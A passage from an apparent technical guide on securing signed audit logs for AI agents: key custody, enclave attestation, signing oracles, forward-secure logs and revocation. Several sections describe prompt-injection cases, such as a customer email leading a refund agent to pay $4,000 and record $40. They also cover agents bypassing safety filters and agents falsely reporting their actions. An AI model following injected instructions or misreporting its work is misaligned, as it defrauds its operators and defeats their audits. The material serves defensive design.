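An administrator of the cloud account cannot copy the key but can give any account permission to use it. The administrator can also delete the key. Existing records can still be verified after that if someone has saved the public key.

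Google Cloud offers Ed25519 only at its "software" protection level, where its servers sign in ordinary software. At the levels that use dedicated hardware, the elliptic-curve options are P-256, P-384 and secp256k1. The operator cannot change a key's protection level after creating it, so moving from software to hardware means creating a new key and distributing a new public key.

Google Cloud also lets customers import keys they generated elsewhere. An operator could keep a copy of such a key, so blocking export from the service does not guarantee that the key exists only there. An auditor who distrusts the operator should ask for evidence that the service or its hardware generated the key.

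### In a hardware module or chip

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs on request. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip that does similar work inside an ordinary computer, and the Secure Enclave is a separate processor in Apple devices. An operator that owns an HSM doesn't have to trust a cloud provider.

Thales, which makes HSMs, documents Ed25519 for at least two of its Luna products. Its *CKM_EC_EDWARDS_KEY_PAIR_GEN* covers key generation on the Luna Cloud HSM and marks it as not FIPS-approved, so organisations that must follow the US government's FIPS rules for cryptographic modules cannot use it. Its *CKM_EDDSA* gives sample code for signing with the Luna USB HSM.

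| Product | Ed25519 | Other elliptic-curve options |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | Yes | P-256, P-384, P-521, secp256k1 |
| Google Cloud KMS, software | Yes | P-256, P-384 |
| Google Cloud KMS, shared or dedicated HSM | No | P-256, P-384, secp256k1 |
| Google Cloud KMS, external key manager | No | P-256, P-384 |
| Thales Luna Cloud HSM | Yes, not FIPS-approved | Depends on the configuration |
| Thales Luna USB HSM | Yes | Depends on the configuration |

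TPMs and the Secure Enclave have traditionally offered P-256 instead of Ed25519. Support varies by chip and firmware version, so a designer should test the actual device before choosing a record format. If the hardware lacks Ed25519, there are three common ways to proceed.

The signer can use P-256, as Sharif's format does, and the private key then stays inside the hardware for its whole life.

The hardware can instead encrypt an Ed25519 key for storage. This protects the key if the disk is stolen, but the signer has to decrypt the key into ordinary memory before using it, and an administrator can copy it from there.

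As a compromise, the hardware's P-256 key can sign a statement each morning that names the date and a new Ed25519 public key. The signer uses the matching private key for that day and then erases it. Someone who copies the private key from the signer's memory can forge records only for that day, as long as verifiers check the statement.

Signing directly with P-256 is probably best for the refund company, because the hardware is there to keep the key from being copied. The daily key makes sense when the device is too slow to sign every record.

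### What attestation proves about an enclave

A trusted execution environment runs a whole program in an isolated area, called an enclave, that the machine's own administrator cannot look into. The program inside can use any signature scheme, including Ed25519. The hardware or cloud provider can also certify which program is running, a procedure known as remote attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the steps:

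1. When the program loads, the platform computes a hash of its code, called the measurement.
2. The program requests an attestation document and includes some data of its own.
3. The platform signs the document, which contains the measurement and the program's data, with a key that traces back to the vendor.
4. The verifier checks this signature and compares the measurement with one computed from the published source code.

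Jin and colleagues use attestation to show that an agent's answer passed through a particular safety filter. In step 2, the program's data is a hash of the user's question and the answer. In their tests on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, the verifier detected all 10 changes to the filter's code, all 100 to the attestation document and all 100 to the answer.

A signer could use the same steps to certify its key. It would generate an Ed25519 key pair inside the enclave and include the public key as its data in step 2. A verifier can then confirm that the private key came from a program with that exact code. If the published code has no function for exporting the key, even the operator cannot copy it, unless the program or the enclave has a security flaw. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds in the tests, far longer than an Ed25519 signature, so it makes sense to attest the key once each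 time the signer starts and then sign records with it.

The verifier has to trust the vendor, which in these tests means trusting AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the enclave. Someone also has to read the source code, because the measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it works properly. Attestation also doesn't show whether the records the operator sends into the enclave are true.

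Jin and colleagues load the developer's agent into the same enclave as the filter, after the enclave is measured. They warn that an agent that can run commands there could bypass the filter, and suggest loading only prompts that cannot execute at that stage. An agent with a shell inside the signer's enclave might also read the signing key, because the enclave keeps the administrator out but does not separate the programs inside it. A coding agent needs to run commands, so its signer should have a separate enclave.

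With everything running in the enclave, responses and safety checks also took 25% to 38% longer. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent. Putting only the signer in the enclave would avoid most of the delay but would still require a machine that supports enclaves.

### The assurance levels of Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator is a design for a separate program that holds an agent's keys. It logs the agent in to outside services, and it signs a record of each such action with an "evidence key" that it uses for nothing else. The service needs to know how well the program protects its keys, so Ganesan defines four levels:

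| Level | Where the keys are | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Ordinary software | A key file |
| AL1 | The operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or only a cloud identity | |
| AL2 | Dedicated hardware, with the rest of the machine not isolated | TPM 2.0, Apple's Secure Enclave |
| AL3 | A trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code | AWS Nitro Enclaves, Intel TDX |

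A service could, for example, require AL2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes a software package. The agent cannot log in without the authenticator, so the authenticator detects every action that needs a login. For local actions such as file edits, it has only the harness's reports, and it labels those records as coming from the harness.

The levels mainly measure how hard a key is to copy. On a laptop at AL2, the authenticator decides whose requests to sign by checking which process started the requesting process. Ganesan acknowledges that this check is ordinary software that an administrator can defeat.

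Ganesan also claims that an administrator cannot stop the authenticator without leaving a provable gap, because its regular signed "heartbeat" messages would stop. That claim seems too strong for AL2, where the administrator cannot copy the evidence key but could have the hardware sign more heartbeats after shutting the authenticator down. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, so nobody has tested either claim.

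### The options compared

In this table, a custody arrangement "stops" a party if it prevents that party from re-signing an altered record. None of the arrangements prevents a harness from sending the signer a false record.

| Where the key is | Who can read it | Who can request signatures | Which parties it stops | What an administrator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harness's process or environment | The harness, and often an agent with a shell | The same | An intruder who can reach only the log | Read the key |
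| A file under the agent's account | Every process in that account | The same | An intruder who can reach only the log or another ordinary account | Read the key |
| A separate account on the same machine | The signer | Programs the signer accepts | The agent, the harness and an intruder in their accounts | Read the key or replace the signer |
| A gateway on another machine | The gateway | Machines and users the gateway accepts | The same parties, even with administrator rights on the agent's machine | Read the key, with administrator rights on the gateway |
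| A cloud key service | Nobody outside the provider | Any account with signing permission | The agent, the harness and an intruder, if they lack that permission | Grant the permission to anyone |
| An HSM or TPM | Nobody, barring a physical attack | Any program with access to the device | The agent, the harness and an intruder, if they lack that access | Have the device sign |
| A separate enclave with attested code | The attested program | Whoever can send it records | The same three, and the operator if the program refuses to sign a second version | Stop the program or send it false records |
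| An independent party's signer | The independent party | The operator's recorder | All four, if the independent party refuses to sign a second version | Stop sending records or send false ones |

Only the options in the last two rows offer much protection against the operator, and both depend on the signer keeping track of what it has already signed. An enclave can lose this information when it restarts, unless it stores the last record number where the operator cannot reset it. Waldrep plans an independent signing service for Pipelock but has not released one, and says it is still unclear who should run it.

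A gateway that keeps its signing key in an HSM or cloud service is a sensible choice for a company whose main concern is the agent or an intruder. If the auditor also distrusts the company, moving the key into better hardware helps less than sending the auditor regular checkpoints.

### How a verifier gets the right public key

A signature check is only as reliable as the verifier's source for the public key. Some logs include that key. Signet's receipts, for example, contain the signer's public key, name and owner. If the verifier takes the key from the log, the 03:00 intruder could change $4,000 to $40, re-sign all three records with a new key pair and insert the new public key, and every signature would match. Signet's documentation states that a receipt doesn't prove that the named owner controls the key.

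The verifier can prevent this by getting the public key in advance through another channel and accepting only that key, which is called pinning. Maxwell's verification program accepts a public key file from outside the log and rejects a log whose key someone has replaced. The refund company can email its public key to the auditor or read it out over the phone.

Pinning is awkward when there are many readers or the signer changes its keys often. The operator can instead publish a list of its keys at a fixed address on its website. Waldrep has prepared support for such a list in Pipelock's Python verifier. The list protects readers against an intruder who can change the log but not the website.

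Keeping the signing key out of the agent's reach does little against the company that operates the agent, because the company controls both the signing keys and the list of public keys. In March, it could change the amount in record 3 of October's records to $40, re-sign those records with a new key, and list the new public key with a start date of 1 October. It could also show the auditor one list and a court another. If a genuine record became embarrassing, the company could remove the matching public key from the list and claim that the key was never its own.

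A certificate from a commercial certificate authority doesn't solve this problem. The authority typically confirms that the applicant controls a domain name. The company does, so the authority will certify the new key as readily as the old one.

The verifier needs proof from someone other than the operator of which key was in use on 5 October. The company can provide this by including the public key in the first checkpoint it sends to its auditor or a witness, before the agent starts work. When the company changes keys, it can use the old key to sign a record that identifies the new one, and the next checkpoint shows when this happened. A company with many keys can list them all in a transparency log, where later changes remain visible.

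Even when a key is attested, an auditor needs to have recorded the public key before the first refund to tell which log to check. The operator can run the same signing program in two enclaves, each with its own key and a genuine attestation document, and have one sign the $4,000 refund and the other sign a $40 refund.

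## How false records get signed without stealing the key

A signing oracle signs anything it receives, so anyone who can send it requests can get the same signatures as someone who holds the key. Even a hardware module that never releases its key can be a signing oracle, because it signs a record of a refund whether or not the refund took place.

### Two ways to record the $4,000 refund

Suppose the refund company keeps its key in a hardware module and gives the agent a tool called `sign_record`. The customer with order 1182 sends an email with hidden instructions for the agent to refund $4,000 but record $40. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads. The agent pays out $4,000 and submits a record of a $40 refund, which the module signs. The record passes every later signature check because nobody has changed it since it was signed. An agent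 that recorded the wrong amount by mistake would leave the same evidence.

Security researchers call a program in the module's position a confused deputy. The attacker lacks the program's authority but gets the program to use it through a legitimate channel. Here the customer cannot sign anything, but the agent can request signatures and follows the customer's instructions.

Now suppose only a gateway has the payment provider's password, so the agent must send its refund calls through it. The gateway copies the order number and amount from the call into a record, forwards the call, adds the provider's answer to the record and has the record signed.

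| | The agent describes the action | The gateway records the action |
|---|---|---|
| Call that reaches the provider | Refund $4,000 on order 1182 | Refund $4,000 on order 1182 |
| The agent's account of it | "Refunded $40" | "Refunded $40" |
| Signed record | Refund $40, paid | Refund $4,000, paid |
| Signature check | Passes | Passes |

The cryptography is the same in both columns, and only the source of the signed bytes differs. The signer must therefore observe the action and compose the record itself. If the recorder and the signer are separate components, the recorder does this work and the signer accepts requests only from the recorder. A gateway that also signed any text sent to it would again let the agent get false records signed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* similarly advises operators to route important actions through a component the agent does not control and let that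 component write the record.

### What a signer can observe

| Where the recorder is | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Between the harness and the model | The prompt and the reply, including any tool call | Whether the harness carried out the call |
| Between the harness and the tools | The arguments of each call and the tool's answer | Actions that bypass those tools |
| On the network | Addresses, times and data volumes, plus the content if it can decrypt the traffic | Changes to local files |
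| In the operating system | Programs started, files changed and connections opened | The purpose of a change, and events on other machines |
| At the service that receives the call | The request and what the service did with it | Everything the agent does elsewhere |

For the refund, a recorder in the operating system would normally log a connection to the payment provider, but encryption would hide whether the amount was $40 or $4,000. A recorder next to the model would log the request for $4,000 but not the payment. The gateway is between the harness and the provider, so it can record both the request and the answer.

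Recording tool calls is not enough for a coding agent. One shell command can start a script that changes hundreds of files, but the recorder captures only the command and the script's printed output. Adding a recorder in the operating system would capture the individual file changes.

Maxwell's signing proxy records only tool calls. It works only with tool servers that run as local programs, so a remote server needs an adapter.

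*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol, Sello, in which the services an agent contacts do the signing. Each service signs a receipt of the interaction, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public transparency log. The payment provider would sign the record of the $4,000 refund with its own key, so neither the agent nor the company operating it could forge the signature. This is attractive for payments, but it requires the provider's cooperation and doesn't cover local actions such as file edits, which involve no outside service.

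Wherever the signer is, the record still depends on the agent's word for some things, such as its reason for the refund, whether it read the refund policy, and whether the item was damaged. A recorder next to the model can show that the model produced a particular explanation, but not that the explanation is correct.

A record of a person's approval can also rest only on the agent's own statement. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a hypothetical case in which an agent emails a document to a press address. The agent logs that a named user confirmed the email in the chat window. The firm's policy requires a separate authorization server to record an approval that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, but the server has no such approval. A draft standard cited in the paper, the AI Identity Management System, states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves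 constitute authorization".

### Labelling what the signer observed

A record can contain both kinds of information if it keeps them apart:

```
{
  "observed": {
    "tool": "refund",
    "order": 1182,
    "amount_cents": 400000,
    "provider_result": "paid"
  },
  "stated_by_agent": {
    "summary": "Refunded $40 for a damaged item"
  }
}
```

The signer decides which part of the record each value belongs in, and always puts the agent's text under `stated_by_agent`. It should build the record with a JSON library instead of pasting strings together. Otherwise, a summary containing quotation marks and braces could end its own field early and add a second `observed` section. Log viewers also have to display the labels so that readers can tell which values came from the agent.

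Even the observed part can contain claims by the agent. If the agent writes "manager approved" in the refund call's note, the gateway has observed those words in the call, but not a manager's approval. It is safer to move such free-text fields to the agent's part of the record, or to label them as contents of the call.

Maxwell's library is stricter. It sorts information into seven categories by origin and has functions for signing only five of them. The other two are the model's own prose and unverified text from tools. In a test, the library blocked all 50 attempts to save model prose in an agent's memory as if it were verified. This restriction makes sense for a memory that the agent will later rely on. An audit log should probably keep the agent's statements, labeled as the agent's, because a signed claim of $40 next to a record of a $4,000 payment is useful evidence.

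The labels also need precise meanings. Maxwell's receipts describe the outcome of a call with two true-or-false fields:

| What happens | `executed` | `ok` |
|---|---|---|
| The tool completes the call | true | true |
| The tool reports a failure | true | false |
| The server rejects the call before running it | false | false |
| The server crashes during the call | true | false |

In a test of 40 calls, ten for each row, the proxy classified every call correctly by these rules. But both values in the last row are cautious assumptions, because the provider may or may not have paid before the crash. A third value, "unknown", would be more accurate.

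Once a log separates statements from observations, software can compare them. Maxwell's program checks whether the actions an agent claims in its final message match the signed receipts. On 60 replies from agents using live tools, it caught 25 of the 26 replies with false claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. It can help a person choose which records to examine, but it raises too many false alarms to be used to decide whether an agent lied.

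### DigiNotar's hardware keys

Some signers cannot follow the design rule, because their job is to sign what others submit. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, signed certificates for websites. It kept its private keys in a hardware module that never released them unencrypted, and using a key required a smartcard and a PIN.

In July 2011 an intruder took over the servers that sent the module its requests. According to Fox-IT's investigation report, *Black Tulip* (2012), the intruder issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates without needing to copy a key. An attacker then used one of them, for Google's domains, to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

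The smartcards failed to prevent this because several keys were active all the time. DigiNotar's servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates with the same keys that signed new certificates. DigiNotar also had no record of when anyone had used a smartcard to activate a key. Fox-IT could rule out misuse of only one group of keys, whose smartcard had reportedly been in a vault throughout.

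DigiNotar's logs had signatures too, but the logging software ran on the servers the intruder controlled. One server's log has an eight-hour gap on 2 July, presumably because the intruder turned logging off, but its files still passed the signature check. Only two log files failed, both from another server. One failure corresponds to an emergency shutdown of that server while it was issuing fraudulent certificates.

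DigiNotar discovered the fraud on 19 July, when a routine test that had stopped working was running again. The test compared certificates with the company's back-office records and found some with no matching record. Fox-IT could not establish how many fraudulent certificates existed, or rule out that the intruder had backdated some to before the break-in. Genuine certificates from the affected authorities therefore had to be revoked as well.

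### A test of hardware keys with AI agents

In August 2026, Sambrook and Sovio of Huawei published *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, a study of the same problem with an AI agent making the requests. They let agents use a hardware-style key to sign documents and Git commits (saved sets of code changes), but did not test signing audit records.

The researchers combined three signing tasks with four attacks hidden in the files the agent read, and ran each combination four times with each of three models, for a total of 144 cases. They told the models to follow every request, so that a model's own caution wouldn't affect the comparison. A fourth model refused nearly every attack anyway, and they left it out of the total.

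| What the attacker wanted | Cases | Successes without the checks | Successes with all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signature on a different document | 72 | 16 | 0 |
| An extra signature before the main task | 36 | 2 | 0 |
| A copy of the private key | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 144 | 26 (18.1%) | 0 |

The 36 cases of key theft should be considered separately, because Sambrook and Sovio's baseline kept the key in an ordinary file, and moving it into the keystore was enough to stop the attack. The other 108 cases test misuse of the signer. With the key in the keystore but no further checks, 18 of them (17%) succeeded.

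The full system checks the agent's identity and session, limits which tools it can use and how many signatures it can request, and uses a language model to judge whether the request fits the user's instructions. The zero results for misuse come mainly from a simpler check. Before the agent reads anything, the operator gives the signer the hash of the document it should sign, and the signer rejects any document with a different hash. The result is convincing for documents the operator can specify in advance, but almost any set of substituted documents would have produced the same result.

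If the operator hasn't specified a document, the system asks a person to approve the request. This also reduced attack success to zero in a separate test, but only because nobody answered and the system treated silence as a refusal. When the requests were legitimate, the test software approved them automatically. The study therefore didn't test how well people can tell good requests from bad ones.

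Sambrook and Sovio report as a central finding that the language-model filter could not be relied on alone, because an attacker who adapted to it could get past it. They say that none of their guarantees depend on the filter. It is still useful for blocking obvious attacks before they reach a person. The prototype's audit log was an ordinary application log with no signatures or hash chain, and they say a production system should add both.

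### Which remedies suit a busy recorder

A recorder for several refund agents might sign 5,000 records a day, or one every 17 seconds on average. The hash check from the Huawei study cannot protect these records directly, because nobody knows a record's contents before the action happens.

Restricting the signer to fixed record types adds little overhead and works at any volume. If the signer accepts only an order number, an amount and a result from a short list, nobody can use it to sign a contract or a software release. But a false entry of "$40, paid" still fits the refund type, so this check limits the kinds of false record an agent can get signed, although it does not prevent them.

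Using separate keys for separate purposes is just as practical. If the company used one key for both documents and audit records, an agent allowed to request document signatures could put a false refund record in a file and have it signed as a document. The signature would also be valid in the audit log. Sambrook and Sovio warn of a related mistake, in which ordinary Git software and the agent's signing service share a key. The Git software communicates directly with the hardware, so a request through it bypasses all the checks. At DigiNotar, a separate key for revocation lists might have let the certificate keys stay inactive for most of the day.

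Rate limits work less well. The limit in the Huawei study was 15 signatures per session, which is reasonable for documents but would quickly stop a busy recorder. A limit high enough for 5,000 accurate records would not stop a single false one that hides a $4,000 refund. An alarm for unusual volume is more useful than a fixed limit. On Sunday 10 July 2011, one DigiNotar server issued 198 fraudulent certificates in four hours, and such an alarm might have revealed the attack that evening instead of nine days later.

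If the signer itself numbers every signature, an intruder who secretly gets a second version of record 3 signed uses up number 4, which is then missing from the log. Investigators could have used such a counter in DigiNotar's signing module to put an upper limit on the number of fraudulent certificates. The counter adds almost no overhead per record, but it cannot expose an agent that records a $4,000 refund as $40, because the false record replaces the true one and uses only one number.

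A language-model filter is unreliable and also too slow for this workload. Sambrook and Sovio's filter handled about 0.8 requests a second, so a burst of 100 records would take about two minutes. Slow hardware can cause similar delays. When 20 agents used one TPM chip at once, requests took 31 seconds on average and 67 of 100 failed, almost all because the agents' sessions expired or ran out of signatures.

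Having a person approve every record is unrealistic. At ten seconds each, 5,000 records a day would take nearly 14 hours, and someone who approves thousands of similar requests soon stops reading them. It is better to ask a person to approve the action, before any money moves, and only where a mistake would be expensive.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* allows one approval to cover a batch, as long as it specifies what each action may do. An employee could approve a morning's list of refunds by order number and amount, through a system the agent cannot write to. If the approved refund for order 1182 is $40, the gateway rejects a call for $4,000 and signs a record of the refusal. Sambrook and Sovio suggest a similar approach for payments, in which the operator fixes the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. For refunds, the employee would have to check the amounts against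 the order system, because a list drafted by the agent could already contain the $4,000 requested in the customer's email.

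## What an intruder can forge after stealing the key

A gateway that composes its own records can stop an agent from getting false ones signed, but an intruder who copies the gateway's private key can sign false records without the gateway. Suppose the signer has used one Ed25519 key for years, and an intruder who breaks in at 03:00 on 6 October finds it in memory. The intruder writes a new record 3 with a $40 refund, dates it 15:08 on 5 October, copies in the previous hash c41a… and signs it. The new record passes the signature check just as the original did. If the log has grown since, the intruder re-signs the later records too, so all the links match.

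The theft also casts doubt on the genuine records. Itkis and Reyzin point out in *Forward-Secure Signatures with Optimal Signing and Verifying* that after a key leaks, nobody can trust any signature made with it, even one made before the leak. The refund company could deny responsibility for the $4,000 refund by blaming the thief, and the signature alone would not prove otherwise.

### Keys that change after every record

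Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, limit the damage by replacing the key after each record. They use a keyed tag similar to HMAC instead of a signature, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy of the first key. For record number j, the logging machine computes:

```
Y(j)   = hash(Y(j−1), E(j), W(j))
Z(j)   = tag of Y(j) under key A(j)
A(j+1) = hash("Increment Hash", A(j))
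```

E is the encrypted record, W is its type, Y is a hash chain, Z is the tag that protects the chain, and A is the secret key. The machine overwrites A(j) as soon as it has A(j+1).

An intruder who arrives after record 3 finds A(4). Computing A(3) from A(4) would require reversing the hash, so the intruder cannot make a new tag for record 3. An intruder who breaks in after the machine has computed the tag for record 3 but before it has replaced the key gets A(3) as well, so the record in progress is always exposed.

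When a log starts, the trusted machine sends a confirmation that goes into the log, so an intruder cannot delete the whole file and claim it never existed. When the log closes, the machine writes a final record and erases the last key. After that, a shortened log would fail the check because nobody can make another final record.

These audit logs need forward integrity, which means that someone who steals the current key still cannot alter earlier records undetected. Bellare and Yee used this term in 1997, and Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* credits them with first defining the property. The more general term, forward security, also covers signatures.

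The trusted machine can calculate every key from the first one, so it can forge records as well as check them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) extended the earlier designs to public keys, which let someone verify the log without being able to forge entries. Bellare and Miner had proposed forward-secure signatures in 1999. In their scheme, the private key changes every period while the public key stays the same, and a verifier needs only the public key and the period's number. Itkis and Reyzin later reduced the computation needed for signing and verifying to that of an efficient ordinary signature scheme.

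Some common logging software already includes forward integrity. The manual page for syslog-ng's *secure-logging* module describes a template that uses a secret key file to encrypt and authenticate each log message. This approach suits a company checking its own logs for intruders better than one that has to convince an outsider that its logs are authentic.

### Hourly keys with ordinary Ed25519

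Ed25519 has no way to change the private key while keeping the public key. *Simple Forward-Secure Signatures From Any Signature Scheme* (Krawczyk, 2001) describes how to get a similar effect from a series of ordinary key pairs. The signer generates a key pair for each period, uses a master key to certify each public key together with its period, and then destroys the master key. The signer can derive the private keys from a chain of secret seeds and so needs to store only the current one. A year of hourly keys needs 8,760 certificates, or about 840 kilobytes at 96 bytes each.

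The signer can also create keys as it goes and have each one certify the next. If it changes keys at half past every hour, it does the following at 02:30:

1. It generates a new key pair.
2. With the old key, it signs a handover record that contains the new public key, the new key's period (02:30 to 03:30) and the number of records so far.
3. It waits until the handover record is safely on disk.
4. It destroys the old private key and signs the next record with the new one.

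Swapping steps 3 and 4 would be risky, because a crash between them could leave the log with no key that a verifier accepts.

The verifier gets the first public key from a trusted source and follows the handovers from there. It must also reject any record whose time or position in the log falls outside the period of the key that signed it. Without this rule, a thief could use the 02:30 key to sign a record dated 15:08 the previous day.

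### A break-in at 03:00

Suppose the refund agent gets busier after midnight and makes a record every three minutes, starting at 00:01. The company changes keys at half past each hour and sends its auditor a checkpoint at quarter past. The night goes as follows, not counting handover records:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:02 to 15:08, 5 October | Records 1 to 3 |
| 00:01 to 02:13, 6 October | Records 4 to 48 |
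| 02:15 | The auditor receives a checkpoint for 48 records |
| 02:16 to 02:28 | Records 49 to 53 |
| 02:30 | The signer changes keys and destroys the old one |
| 02:31 to 02:58 | Records 54 to 63 |
| 03:00 | The intruder takes over the signer and copies the current key |
| 09:00 | The company discovers the intruder and removes them |

The intruder's options depend on when the signer made each record:

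| Records | Can the intruder forge a new version? | Can the intruder delete them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 48 | No, the keys no longer exist | Yes, but the auditor's checkpoint exposes the loss |
| 49 to 53 | No, the key no longer exists | Yes, along with everything after them |
| 54 to 63 | Yes | Yes |
| 64 onwards | Yes | Yes |

Any change to records 1 to 48 will show. The forged record 3 from the start of this section now fails verification because the intruder does not have the key for 15:08.

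With one fixed key, the intruder could have rewritten records 49 to 63. Hourly keys reduce the number from 15 to 10, a modest gain because the checkpoint already protects the first 48. Without checkpoints, a fixed key would expose all 63 records, and hourly keys would still expose only 10. Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that are often offline, and say the problem does not arise if a machine can send every record to a trusted machine over a reliable connection. A company that already sends frequent checkpoints should probably make sure they arrive before it puts much effort into changing keys.

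The signer could also change keys after every record, as in the 1998 scheme. Each record would include the next public key, which adds 32 bytes, and the signer would have to generate a new key each time, which takes about as much work as signing. An intruder who stole the current key could then forge only the record in progress.

Requiring the operator to destroy signing keys does not restrain a dishonest one, because it can keep copies. An auditor cannot verify that the keys were destroyed, except perhaps where an attested enclave generates them and its published code erases them.

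### Deleting the end of the log

An intruder can delete records 49 to 53 but cannot replace them. Ma and Tsudik consider this truncation realistic because the records just before a break-in are likely to show how it happened. They found that the schemes of Bellare and Yee, Schneier and Kelsey, and Holt all left logs open to truncation. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the trusted machine cannot determine how many records the log should contain until the logging machine next contacts it or the log closes.

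If the intruder cuts the log back to record 48, the 02:30 handover record disappears too, and nobody can make a new one because the old key is gone. Without it, a verifier would reject anything signed with the stolen key. The intruder has to leave the log ending at record 48, as if the signer had crashed just after 02:15, and the company can check whether that crash happened.

If certificates are prepared in advance, the intruder can use the stolen key without a handover. They can delete records 49 to 53, link a forged record dated 02:31 to record 48, and continue the log from there. The gap of about fifteen minutes then looks like inactivity. The company can prevent this by requiring each key to sign a closing record with the number of records so far, and verifiers to reject any period that lacks one.

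Ma and Tsudik propose a different remedy. The signer merges each new signature or tag into a single running value and erases the individual ones. After record 53, the value covers all 53 records. To shorten the log to 48 records, the intruder would need the value from 02:13, which the signer has overwritten. The intruder can add to the running value, or discard it and start a new log, but cannot remove anything from the running value.

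When all the signatures are combined into one, a single damaged record makes the whole log fail, and checking one refund requires every record. If the signer also keeps the individual signatures so that auditors can check records separately, an intruder can combine the first 48 into a valid signature for just those records. Ma and Tsudik describe an extension that prevents this. Ed25519 has no standard way to combine signatures, so closing records are the simpler choice for the refund log.

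Because the newest record's hash depends on all earlier ones, an auditor might check the links and then only the newest signature. An intruder with the 02:30 key can exploit this shortcut by changing record 3 to $40, recomputing every later hash and signing the last record again. The old signatures in between no longer match, but the auditor doesn't check them. In a log with changing keys, the auditor therefore has to check every signature.

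### Why old keys are hard to destroy

Schneier and Kelsey assume that the logging machine can irretrievably delete a key from its short-term memory. On an ordinary server, a deleted key can survive in several places. When memory runs short, the operating system may move some of its contents to an area of the disk called swap. A crash can save the program's memory to a file. A snapshot of a virtual machine may include everything in memory, and a nightly backup copies any key stored as a file. Overwriting a file on a solid-state drive may leave the old data in another part of the drive.

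Suppose the company's cloud provider takes a snapshot of the signer at 15:10 on 5 October, and the intruder finds it in March. It contains the key for 14:30 to 15:30, which signed record 3. How much the intruder can forge depends on where the later keys came from:

| Source of the next key | What the snapshot allows the intruder to forge |
|---|---|
| A hash of the current key | Everything from 14:30 on |
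| A set of keys prepared in advance and stored on the signer | Everything from 14:30 on |
| A fresh key, certified by the current one | A rival version of the log from 14:30 on |
| A fresh key, certified by a separate machine | Records from 14:30 to 15:30 only |

In the last case, a forged record 3 also breaks the link from the first record made after 15:30, so the intruder would have to delete all the later records as well. Having a separate machine certify the keys therefore seems worth the trouble. That machine has to set the dates itself and certify only one key per hour, or an intruder on the signer could ask for a key dated last week. Once the company has removed the intruder, it can also get a clean key from the same machine without having to introduce that key to the auditor by phone.

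The signer should keep its private keys in memory that the operating system cannot swap out, turn off crash dumps, and stay out of the snapshot and backup schedules. The running value that Ma and Tsudik propose needs the same protection. A backup from 02:15 would contain both the shorter log and its matching value, so the intruder could restore them together. Public keys should be backed up, because nobody can check the old records without them.

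### Revoking a key by someone else's clock

When the company discovers the theft at 09:00, it has to revoke the key by telling readers to stop accepting its signatures. Telling them to reject only records dated after 03:00 would not stop the thief, who can backdate forged records. Rejecting every record signed with the key would also discard the genuine ones.

The revocation rule has to use a time that the signer did not write. If an outsider had a record, or a checkpoint covering it, before the theft, the record stays valid. Readers reject every other record signed with the stolen key, whatever date it contains. Sello, the receipt protocol described earlier, also proposes revocation by log time.

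Suppose the company uses one fixed key and the theft happened at 03:00:

| Record | Date in the record | First checkpoint that covers it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original record 3, for $4,000 | 15:08, 5 October | 15:15, 5 October | Accept |
| The intruder's record 3, for $40 | 15:08, 5 October | None | Reject |
| Record 60, genuine | 02:49, 6 October | 03:15, 6 October | Reject |
| Record 64, made after the break-in | 03:01, 6 October | 03:15, 6 October | Reject |

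Record 60 may be accurate, but the intruder had fifteen minutes to rewrite it before the auditor received a checkpoint. With hourly keys, a reader who believes the signer destroyed the old key at 02:30 could still accept records 49 to 53.

The cut-off has to be when the break-in happened, not when it was discovered. Between 03:00 and 09:00 the auditor received six checkpoints from a signer the intruder controlled, and with a cut-off at 09:00 the auditor would accept all of them. The estimated time of the break-in may also be wrong, because, as Schneier and Kelsey warn, a careful intruder could log a fake attack hours after the real one. If the evidence is unclear, setting the cut-off at the last checkpoint before the earliest plausible break-in is safer, though each extra hour excludes 20 of the busy agent's genuine records.

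A dishonest company could exploit this caution by falsely reporting that the theft happened at 15:00 on 5 October, which would let it disown the $4,000 refund. Its contract with the auditor can prevent this by holding the company responsible for every record that the auditor's checkpoints covered before the company reported a theft. Third parties who relied on those records might still need the earlier cut-off.

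Where no outside auditor is available, machines can hold evidence of each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe how two logging machines exchange the latest values of their hash chains, and each records the other's value in its own log. If an intruder captures one machine and rewrites entries made before an exchange, its log will no longer match the hash stored on the other. This would suit a company with several refund agents, although someone who controls all its machines could rewrite every log so that they still match.

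### A copied key and a key locked in a device

Keeping the signer's key in a hardware module that won't export it also limits forgery, because the intruder can use the key only while they have access to the module. At 03:00 they can have the module sign a new record 3 with yesterday's date, but they can't sign anything more after the company removes them at 09:00.

| | Copied key | Non-exportable key |
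|---|---|---|
| Sign backdated records during the break-in | Yes | Yes |
| Sign new records after removal | Yes, from any computer | No |
| Use records signed during the break-in later | Yes | Yes |

The last row matters because in six hours an intruder could use a fast module to sign thousands of alternative records and keep them for later. The main danger is alternative versions of past records, because a record prepared for next week would need the hash of the record just before it, which the intruder cannot predict.

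After removing the intruder, the company still needs to revoke and replace the key and tell readers the cut-off, but it can be confident that the intruder can't forge any more signatures. The module can protect records made before the break-in by generating a new key each hour and deleting the old one. A key that never existed outside the module is also much less likely to turn up in a backup.

### The theft from DigiCert's CT2 log

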